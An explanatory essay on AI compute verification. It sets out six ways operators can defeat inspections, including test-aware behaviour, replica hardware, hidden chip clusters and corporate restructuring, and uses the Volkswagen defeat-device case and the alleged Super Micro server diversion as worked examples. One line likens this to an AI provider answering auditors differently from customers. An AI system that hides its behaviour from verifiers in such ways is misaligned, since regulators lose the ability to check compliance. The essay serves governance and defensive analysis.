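# How AI verification depends on institutions and holds up when operators change the systems being verified

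## Verification, operators and the institutions around them

Verification is checking whether another party is keeping a rule. Nuclear inspectors do this by accounting for a country's uranium, and tax auditors by going through a company's books. Governments and researchers now want to do the same for artificial intelligence, where the rule might concern how much computing power goes into a model, what data the developer used, or whether the company ran the safety tests it promised. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models, lists four methods: audits by people, software that keeps records which are hard to falsify, hardware that produces evidence of what a developer did, and legal protection for employees who speak up.

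Much of the interest in AI verification comes from the prospect of agreements between states. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that such agreements can hinge on whether each side can tell if the other is complying. The prospect has since become less hypothetical. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. It is hard to pace a rival's research without a way to check how fast it is moving. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues set out approaches that the US and China might develop together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, cautioning that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

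### A cap on chips

Suppose a government bars any company from training AI models on more than 10,000 specialised AI chips. One company owns 30,000. It registers 10,000 for training and uses the other 20,000 to answer customers' requests, which requires much less communication between chips. Each of those 20,000 therefore carries a limiter, a small sealed device that slows the chip's connection to neighbouring chips enough to make large-scale training impractical. Every few months, an inspector picks serial numbers at random from the company's list and checks the seals in person.

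The numbers and the limiter are invented, but similar serious proposals exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes limits on the bandwidth between chips, so that inspectors can tell permitted uses from prohibited training. If no available method gives enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the hardware off.

In the example, the company is the prover, the party that must show it is keeping the rule, and the government's inspectorate is the verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for checking rules on AI training, uses the two words this way. It also assumes that the prover may want to break the rule, but will do so only if it can still look compliant. The operator is whoever runs the machines from day to day, in this case the company's own data-centre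 staff, though it could also be a cloud provider the company pays. The verification scheme consists of the limiters, the seals and the random draws. The verification regime is that scheme together with the law that sets the cap, the inspectors and their right to enter the building, and the penalty for a broken seal.

### What an operator can change

A verification scheme can work as its engineers intended and still fail, because the people it constrains also run the facility. Harack and colleagues make this point briefly in discussing socio-technical systems, meaning equipment together with the people, organisations and rules involved in running it. They write that a regime that relies on operators must be "robust not just to technical circumvention, but to operators intentionally changing the systems".

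The passage contains two demands. First, the check should survive changes around it. An intact seal should still mean the same thing after the company rewires the hall, moves chips to another site or hands the building to a contractor. Second, the check should help keep its own guarantee true, even though its surroundings may work against it. A seal does a little of this if breaking it triggers a visit, as does a list of chips if someone compares it with the manufacturer's sales records.

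An essay in The Regulatory Review on how organisations buy AI reaches a similar view from safety engineering. A smoke detector protects a building only if there is also an evacuation plan and a fire service, and a sensor in an aircraft engine helps only if a mechanic reads it and can act on it. The essay therefore treats the control itself as a socio-technical system. This comparison supports the second demand well but the first less well, because an operator under inspection, unlike a fire, has every reason to study the inspection.

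Harack and colleagues mention a couple of things an operator might do, such as keeping a secret parallel system, but a fuller list has six entries.

1. The operator can behave differently under test. A company that knows the inspection dates can have every limiter back in place the night before. Shavit's design has chips save copies of the model in their memory at random moments, because an operator who knew the timetable could swap in a fake model just before each save. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends short-notice, randomly timed inspections, partly to prevent cover-ups.

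2. It can show the verifier a different object: a dummy server in the rack, say, or a chip with a copied serial number. Looking harder does not always settle the matter. Harack and colleagues know of no way to map an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical.

3. It can change the system after the check, by taking the limiters off once the inspector has gone home. The trick also works in reverse. Shavit worries about an operator who runs old firmware (a chip's built-in software) that keeps no logs, and installs the approved version shortly before the visit.

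4. It can keep a second system out of sight, in another building or behind a wall. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies the design of nuclear facilities, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that analogous checks on data centres could rule out hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

5. It can control access or the flow of information. The company's staff hold the keys, export the logs and decide who answers the inspector's questions. A perfectly preserved log proves little if the operator chose what went into it.

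6. It can rearrange the organisation so that the rule no longer applies. If the cap binds each company, the company can become three companies with 10,000 training chips each. Shavit considers several owners who each contribute a few chips to one shared training run, and suggests that an international verifier treat all owners as a single large one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to a simpler workaround for rules that depend on a chip's location, which is to rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction.

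Unlike the other cases, the reorganisation requires nobody to lie, since every seal is intact and every list is accurate. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls a hidden cluster of chips a detection problem, and a run distributed across firms or jurisdictions a problem of accounting and attribution. Better sensors help with the hidden cluster, but for the distributed run, the legal definition of "company" may matter more than the design of the seal.

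A regime cannot simply forbid changes to data centres, because AI chips often need maintenance or fail entirely, as Harack and colleagues note. Losing contact with a chip therefore does not prove that anyone has cheated. If one chip in twenty failed each year, the company in the example would have honest reasons to remove about 1,000 limiters annually, or nearly three a day, and a few hundred dishonest removals could go unnoticed among them. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at the start and then return when the prover asks to replace or upgrade equipment, for random visits, and for challenge inspections demanded by the verifier. Somebody has to receive the prover's requests, keep the records, and have the power to approve or refuse changes, which a seal cannot do.

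### Seals, signatures and commitments

Engineers have tools that limit what an operator can change unnoticed. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference slow, costly or difficult. Tamper-evident hardware leaves a trace of interference that the verifier can find, but does not prevent it. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, which the verifier can check from a distance. The signature depends on the chip's root of trust (a secret key and the circuitry around it) and is worthless if the operator gets the key. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The prover hands over the code first and the data later, and the two will not match if anyone has altered the data in between.

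According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, and an operator has that access. Shavit proposes sending people to inspect the chips, arguing that most such attacks leave physical damage that is very hard to hide from a later inspection. Commitments are also limited, because they show that a record has not changed since the prover committed to it, but not that the record was true at the time.

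Cameras and entrance monitoring partly fill the gap between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, plus cameras, probably installed by the inspectors themselves, to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something a verifier could deploy today, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The same survey cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring for active deception. The scale's inventors describe its highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", and the organizational obstacles deserve as much attention as the technical ones.

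These tools work best against swapped parts and undisclosed modifications. They help much less with a second data centre or a corporate reorganisation, because a seal provides no information about machines that were never sealed.

### Claims that something is absent

The cap on chips amounts to a negative claim that no chip outside the registered 10,000 is training the company's models. Negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, as Harack and colleagues remark, but to prove it has none, it must account for every place where one could be. The same is true of software. According to The Regulatory Review, one working attack proves that a program has a vulnerability, but no test can prove that it has none, so developers have to argue for that from the program's design.

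Harack and colleagues describe three ways verifiers cope. They base the process on declarations, because a declared site is a concrete claim that an inspector can test. In parallel, they search for omissions and inconsistencies using satellite images, intelligence or electricity records. They also track finite inputs. If manufacturers have sold 30,000 chips to the company and inspectors have accounted for 29,500, an undeclared training run can use at most the remaining 500.

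That last method is the most powerful of the three, but it works only if the total is correct. Secret chip production would make the total wrong, and so would chips made before the regime began. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of these older chips were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to locate. Shavit accepts that the system therefore cannot reliably detect training runs below some minimum size. This may be tolerable for a rule about the very largest runs, but it would make a rule about modest ones almost useless.

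### Why provers resist inspection

Letting inspectors see more is the obvious remedy, but provers can have reasons to resist even when they aren't cheating. An inspector who enters a company's halls to check limiters also learns how many chips the company has, how it connects them and which customers it serves. If some of those customers are military, a foreign inspector learns something about the country's defences. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that demonstrates compliance may also make the prover less secure.

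Arms control negotiators have repeatedly had to weigh the need for inspections against the secrets that inspectors could learn. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The United States needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checking.

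The tradeoff also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Shavit proposes treating a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as financial auditors do. But Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. A refusal alone doesn't show whether an operator is hiding a violation or an ordinary secret. Financial auditors can treat refusal as a sign of guilt because the law already defines what they may see. An inspectorate needs similar rules before any dispute over access arises, and setting them is a job for negotiators more than engineers.

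Cryptography may ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed piece of code on its private data and show the other party only the result, while assuring them that the right code ran on the right data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of these techniques. The techniques also let the verifier keep its tests secret, so that the prover can't tailor a system to pass them. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined great power.

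Daley is more doubtful. Even a narrow stream of compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if a rival combined it with power data, satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also keep the reports and analyse them again later with better AI. Daley considers it a conjecture that monitors can separate the compliance signal from the secret against a hostile state. That seems right for states, but the objection is much weaker between a domestic regulator and a company, because the regulator already has legal access to a good deal of confidential material.

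### What a random sample can establish

Nobody wants to inspect 20,000 limiters every few months, so the inspectors take a sample. Let $f$ be the share of items in violation, $d$ the chance that a check exposes a violation when the inspector reaches one, and $n$ the number of items checked. A single check then exposes a violation with probability $fd$ and comes up empty with probability $1-fd$. If the checks are independent, all $n$ of them come up empty with probability $(1-fd)^n$, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

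$$P = 1-(1-fd)^n$$

Suppose the company has removed 200 of the 20,000 limiters, so $f$ is 1%, and inspectors always notice a missing limiter when they check a chip, so $d$ is 1. With 300 checks, $P$ is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Inspectors who check 1.5% of the chips will therefore very probably catch a violation that affects only 1% of them. If the company had removed 2,000 limiters, 29 checks would have given the same assurance.

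Designers of AI verification schemes rely on this arithmetic. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a scheme for auditing how a provider adapts and runs a model, gives the example of a record with 1,000 blocks, 10% of them compromised. A client who checks only ten blocks has about a 65% chance of noticing. *SciCheck* (2026) tested the same odds experimentally, using a framework in which a verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments of a training run to see whether the claimed results come out. The researchers forged runs in which a tenth of the segments had never taken place, and checked ten segments of each. The formula allows at most 35% of such forgeries to pass, and between 31% and 49% did. In the worst group, 22 of 45 passed, and in 21 of those the draw had missed every fabricated segment. When half the segments were fake, none passed. Allowing for chance, the formula held up, but $d$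 was 1 by construction because the fabricated segments would fail any check that landed on them.

Shavit uses the formula to calculate how many chips an inspectorate must visit. One example is a training run that would occupy 314 of an owner's 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year, which makes the share $f$ about 0.3%. If each chip saves a copy of its memory every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding an incriminating copy after a month, so $d$ is 0.95. Catching the run with 90% probability then takes 771 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that an agency would need roughly 232 inspectors to find a run of about that size anywhere in a world with ten million faster chips, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

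If the company's operator replaces the 200 missing limiters with imitations that a check exposes only one time in a hundred, $d$ falls from 1 to 0.01. With the same 300 random visits, $P$ is now $1-0.9999^{300}$, about 3%. Getting back to 95% would take some 30,000 checks, more than the number of chips. Inspecting every limiter once would give about 87%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the checks as independent. If all the imitations came from one workshop, a test that misses the first will probably miss the rest.

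The company could also leave the limiters alone and buy 5,000 more chips through another firm without listing them. Then $f$ is zero among the listed chips, so $P$ is zero after 300 checks or after 20,000.

In each case the statistics are correct, but the assumptions about the operator fail. Inspectors assume that the item they are shown is genuine, that the list they sample from is complete, or that the operator cannot influence which items are drawn. The last assumption fails as soon as staff can say that certain racks are unavailable that day. Drawing more samples from an incomplete list does not reveal what is missing from it. Shavit's remedy for incomplete lists lies mostly outside the data centre. The governments of chip-making countries would have to track each chip from the factory to its owner, and inspectors would periodically confirm that the owner still has it.

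## Volkswagen's diesel cars and the emissions test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen (VW) and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. VW admitted this in a statement of facts it agreed with the US Justice Department when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The case is mainly an example of the first of the six kinds of operator change, different behaviour under test, and it is unusually well documented.

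### The test on rollers

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, and also needs approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. Both agencies rely on a laboratory test. A technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The technician then drives it through a published sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The NOx limit was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

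The test was a sound measurement. Every car follows the same speeds under similar conditions, so the results are repeatable and regulators can compare models. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives figures for one VW diesel in the laboratory and on the road. In CARB's laboratory it emitted 0.016 grams per kilometre, and three runs differed by only a couple of thousandths of a gram. On a long road trip it averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre. The standard deviation was 0.21, because hills, speed and traffic all affect the result. A regulator with only road readings would have had trouble telling whether high emissions came from the engine or from a steep road.

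The low laboratory readings were also accurate for the cars on the rollers, but it was a mistake to infer that the cars would emit as little elsewhere.

To get a car certified, the manufacturer also had to describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving is a "defeat device" unless it falls under an exception, such as protecting the engine from damage, and the EPA would not certify a car that had one. But regulators learned about these devices from the manufacturer's own application, and VW left its defeat device out of the application.

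### How the software worked

On 18 September 2015, the EPA sent VW a notice of violation describing software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". In normal driving, the software cut back the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

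VW's engineers began this work in 2006, after their supervisors realised they could not design a diesel that would meet the coming American limits and still attract enough buyers. They borrowed the idea from Audi, a VW subsidiary. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor heard objections from some engineers, decided to go ahead, and in effect told those present not to get caught. Audi's larger 3.0-litre engine cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution. By injecting less of it on the road than in tests, Audi could fit a smaller tank and leave more room in the boot.

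Around 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched only when it recognised a test. They also added a check for steering-wheel movement, because the wheel isn't turned during a dynamometer test. VW installed the new version in new cars and later, during maintenance, in cars that customers already owned, so it was also changing the system after the check. It told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

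More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because $d$ in the sampling formula was close to zero for every affected car. The EPA could have tested all 585,000 of them in the laboratory and passed nearly all of them. Testing a larger sample would also fail to expose an AI provider that answers auditors differently from customers.

### Three cars on the road

Researchers had already measured high NOx emissions on European roads when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to run the study that exposed the discrepancy. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the study team, the ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in America to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The project was small, with an award of about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and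 colleagues (2016).

In 2013 the team drove three diesel cars, with portable instruments on board, on five routes in California: a highway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The researchers first checked each car for fault codes. They started each drive with a warm engine, which favoured the cars, since cold engines usually emit more. CARB tested two of the three cars in its own laboratory.

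| Car | NOx on the rollers (limit about 0.04 g/km) | NOx on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (VW) | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (VW) | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

Car A thus emitted roughly 30 to 60 times as much per kilometre on the road as on the rollers. A worn part or a bad batch of fuel is unlikely to explain the difference, because both tests used the same car.

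Still, Thompson and colleagues had measured a gap without identifying its cause, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Car C, which was not one of the suspect VWs, also did badly on the mountain road. Car A emitted up to 90% more NOx while burning soot out of its particle filter, and Car B stayed under the limit on flat highway at a steady speed. Terrain and engine technology clearly affected emissions, so the gap could have had an innocent explanation.

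### From a discrepancy to an admission

Some VW employees learned of the results in March 2014. By late April, a task force was briefing a supervisor on the fines VW might face per car. Supervisors decided to appear cooperative while concealing the software, and on 1 October employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the gap.

In December 2014 VW notified the authorities of a voluntary recall, but the recall did not fix the problem. CARB kept testing the cars and asking increasingly specific questions, and in August 2015 the two sides were still discussing why emissions were higher on the road. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the whole exchange lasted more than 18 months.

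A threat to withhold approval of the 2016 models broke the deadlock. On 18 August, VW supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day, hoping to get those models approved. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. VW formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. By then, employees had begun deleting documents. About 40 of them eventually deleted thousands, many of which the company later recovered.

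The road study and CARB's retests established that the gap was real and that VW's fixes had not closed it, but more than a year of testing did not reveal the cause. Regulators did not need to find the cause themselves, because they could withhold approval of the 2016 models until VW explained it. Delay had suited VW while the argument was about cars it had already sold, but now it kept the company from selling new ones. The employee's decision to speak also mattered, and no test or statute guaranteed it.

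The 3.0-litre cars show that the power to approve cars achieves little on its own. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 versions until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely told CARB that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day. A week after the EPA's notice in September, CARB told all manufacturers that it would use enhanced testing procedures on diesels. The EPA sent a similar letter, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. On 2 November, CARB (2015) wrote to VW that its tests had found evidence of a defeat device in the 3.0-litre cars as well. VW publicly denied it that day, and Audi admitted it on 19 November.

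In March, CARB had leverage but relied on Audi's word, and Audi gave it a false assurance. In the autumn, regulators had test results and got an admission within three weeks. The comparison is imperfect because VW had already confessed once by then, which made a second denial harder to sustain. But it suggests that a verifier should not lift a sanction on the prover's word alone.

VW paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties under the 2017 agreements, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. It also had to accept an outside compliance monitor and test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

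### Europe had the readings first

European regulators had evidence. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing a road test. But Europe had no authority in CARB's position. A manufacturer could apply to the approval body of any member state, and that body's approval was valid throughout the EU. A strict body therefore risked losing applicants to a more lenient one, and could not keep a car off its country's roads simply by refusing to approve it.

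It was also unclear whether the German authority's approvals, recalls and update orders had any binding effect in England. The High Court there held a two-week hearing on the question in October 2024 (Blackstone Chambers, 2024).

Since September 2017 the EU has required new types of car to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments, in addition to the laboratory test. Since September 2020 it has also required national authorities to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers. Manufacturers can still choose where to apply for approval, but the choice helps them less now that another authority may buy the car and test it again.

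### What counts as a defeat device

The English litigation over diesel cars shows that good measurements do not settle whether anyone broke the rule. It involves about 1.6 million claims against sixteen manufacturers. The trial covered 20 sample vehicles from five of the manufacturers, and on 10 July 2026 the judge, Lady Justice Cockerill, found prohibited defeat devices in three of those vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns.

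The result depended largely on the definition of a defeat device. According to the High Court's own summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a device qualifies only if it senses some feature of the test and has the purpose of making the emission controls work better during the test. Controls that work less well on the road do not meet the definition for that reason alone. The two sides also agreed that these cars, built between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test.

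Two kinds of device met this definition and were therefore unlawful, and both relied on timers. Constable (2026) describes them in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later ruling in the same litigation. The Mercedes device altered engine cooling. It worked only within certain ranges of temperature and air pressure, and its timer ran slightly longer than the official test. The Peugeot-Citroën device split fuel injection into two under conditions that matched the most demanding part of the test. In a road test it operated for one second.

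Cockerill also recorded what she would have found if the law were broader. By the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 vehicles would then have contained prohibited devices. The count differs from three only because of the legal reading, since the cars and the test data are the same.

The burden of proof also matters, because an authority that can withhold approval before a sale needs much less evidence than a buyer who sues a decade later. The English claimants had to prove that each device reduced the effectiveness of the controls, and the court found none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx entirely satisfactory. The American regulators faced a similar difficulty in 2015, but they could leave VW to explain the gap between test and road emissions.

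The judgment established that buyers can sue over a breach of the emissions rules, which Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) calls a significant consolation in an otherwise decisive win for the manufacturers. The claimants argue that the definition is too narrow and conflicts with rulings of the EU's top court. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that legal experts think devices the EU treats as unlawful may now be lawful in England and Wales. On 8 October the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The court kept the autumn trial on damages for Mercedes alone. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has told the court it owes the buyers nothing because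 they suffered no loss.

### The cues that remain

Road testing removed the cue that VW had relied on, a fixed sequence of speeds driven without turning the steering wheel, but it left others. Official road tests still have rules about temperature, altitude, duration and driving style, because manufacturers need to know what they have to meet. The Mercedes device dates from the era of laboratory tests, but it relied on the limits of the permitted conditions, and road tests have such limits too. These can be quite narrow, and can exclude many British winter mornings. Cockerill put "normal" driving conditions at 3°C to 30°C and no more than about 600 metres above sea level.

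A gap between test and road emissions can also persist without a defeat device. In 2024 the European Commission published readings from fuel meters inside cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about a fifth more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much as in the test, largely because their owners charged them less than the test assumes. These figures cover carbon dioxide rather than NOx. Better detection of defeat devices would not fix a test that overestimates how much owners charge their cars.

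The EU's newest standard, Euro 7, goes further by collecting evidence during ordinary driving. The EU has applied it to new types of car and van since 29 November 2026 and will extend it to nearly all new cars and vans a year later. The limits on exhaust gases hardly change, according to Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The larger change is an on-board monitor that tracks emissions continuously and can alert the driver, the mechanic and the authorities, by cable or wirelessly. If the monitor is always on, the car's software cannot pick out the times when emissions are being measured.

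Euro 7 also addresses cheating by vehicle owners. Origo gives the example of drivers who have the particle filter removed or the exhaust recirculation blocked after the manufacturer has passed every test. The regulation's opening article, as reproduced by EU Monitor, covers security against tampering and cyberattack alongside market checks. Another European Union regulation, from 2025, sets rules for manufacturers on "manipulation devices and manipulation strategies".

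The carmaker supplies the monitor, which is an obvious weakness. A company prepared to write software that recognises a test could also write software that under-reports emissions. So an independent tester still has to drive the car with separate instruments and compare their readings with the monitor's, much as West Virginia University compared emissions on the road with emissions on the rollers. The rule that approval bodies must refuse new vehicle types that fall short of Euro 7 has applied for less than a week, so it is too early to know how often anyone will make that comparison.

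## AI servers diverted after export, and proposals to track chips

Export control officers have to verify where a machine is, and it may have already left the country they are visiting. Prosecutors in New York allege that a group smuggled AI servers to China in 2024 and 2025 and left replicas behind for inspectors to count. One of the accused has pleaded guilty and another denies the charges. The US Congress is now close to requiring some means of tracking exported chips.

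### The licence rule and the checks behind it

Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. The rule also covers re-exports, so a company in Thailand that passes a server on to a customer in Shanghai needs a licence too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Commerce Department restricts items that could add significantly to another country's military potential. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Trump administration has allowed sales of one slightly older chip, the H200, case by case.

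Enforcing the rule requires evidence that none of the chips sold to permitted customers has ended up in China. That evidence is hard to get because Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market, sells mainly to manufacturers that build the chips into servers and sell those to cloud companies and dealers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

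Sellers and governments check where exported AI servers go by asking for papers that name the end user. Companies also audit their customers, and officials visit after shipment. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a report on a Taiwanese smuggling case, describes the process for Nvidia's B300 chip. Nvidia must first put the buyer on a whitelist. The buyer then signs a statement of who will use the servers and for what, and both Nvidia and the server manufacturer review it. The buyer may not resell the servers, and an order of eight or more also requires a site visit. After delivery, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send an officer to check whether the servers are at the declared location.

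Everyone involved in these checks has a stake in the sale except the government officer, who arrives last. The buyer writes the statement and controls the warehouse, and the company's auditors work for a firm that earns money when the order goes through.

### What prosecutors allege about Super Micro

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and led business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

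According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes to be shipped to China. The U.S. Department of Justice puts Company-1's purchases at about $2.5 billion over 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

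As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to the indictment, as recounted in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped Company-1 manage access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

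The group also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its servers. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. According to the indictment, as quoted by Scannell (2026) in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Sun sent photographs and videos of staged replicas to one of the compliance auditors, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 instead of carrying out the audit.

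Some of the same replicas reappeared when the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases in December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them beforehand. The two allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then packed the replicas in Super Micro's boxes.

This is mainly a case of showing the verifier a different object, in the terms used for the company with 30,000 chips. But the replicas would have been of little use without control over who visited the warehouse and what they reported. That control allegedly extended into Super Micro's management.

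### One guilty plea and one denial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether Sun will cooperate. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge is due to sentence Sun in September 2027.

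Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved the start of the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Sun's plea therefore makes it very hard to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it does not establish who else took part. A jury has yet to hear the evidence against Liaw. Where Liaw and Chang are concerned, the $2.5 billion figure, the lifted holds and the friendly auditor remain allegations.

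### Who had a chance to notice

In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a review led by one of the company's board members examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had evaded export controls or knew of diverted products. Prosecutors say the conspiracy began around October 2023, which would mean it was under way during the review. The sample was small, but a larger one might not have helped much, because false documents are meant to look genuine.

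A second inquiry by Super Micro's independent directors, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. Gerut notes that the company gave few details of the inquiry's findings.

Reuters had already reported in 2024 that Chinese buyers had obtained banned Nvidia chips in servers from Super Micro and others, according to *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026). When the reporters asked Nvidia in March 2026 whether it had known of the alleged smuggling, it did not immediately answer, but it said that enforcement was "rigorous and effective".

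The outcome of the Commerce Department's inspection is less clear. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the December staging an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not say whether it fooled the officer or what first led investigators to Company-1. The evidence it describes consists of camera footage, photographs, false documents, and messages about quantities, Chinese delivery addresses and ways to hide the scheme. Most of this is ordinary evidence in a criminal investigation, but an auditor has no power to obtain someone's private messages.

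The replicas did not work, so an auditor could have exposed them by picking a server at random and asking Company-1 to switch it on. One server would probably have been enough, because almost every server in the warehouse was in violation, which put $f$ in the sampling formula close to 1. Looking at the labels had a $d$ close to zero.

Electricity use was another clue. Suppose that each server cost $350,000, held eight chips and drew ten kilowatts, which are plausible round numbers for this kind of machine. Then $2.5 billion would have bought about 7,000 servers with 57,000 chips, drawing about 70 megawatts when running. A power bill of that size would be hard to fabricate, since the utility company has its own copy. If an auditor had been told that the servers were not running, the auditor could have asked why anyone would leave billions of dollars' worth of quickly ageing hardware unused.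 The allegedly false leases suggest that somebody expected questions about space.

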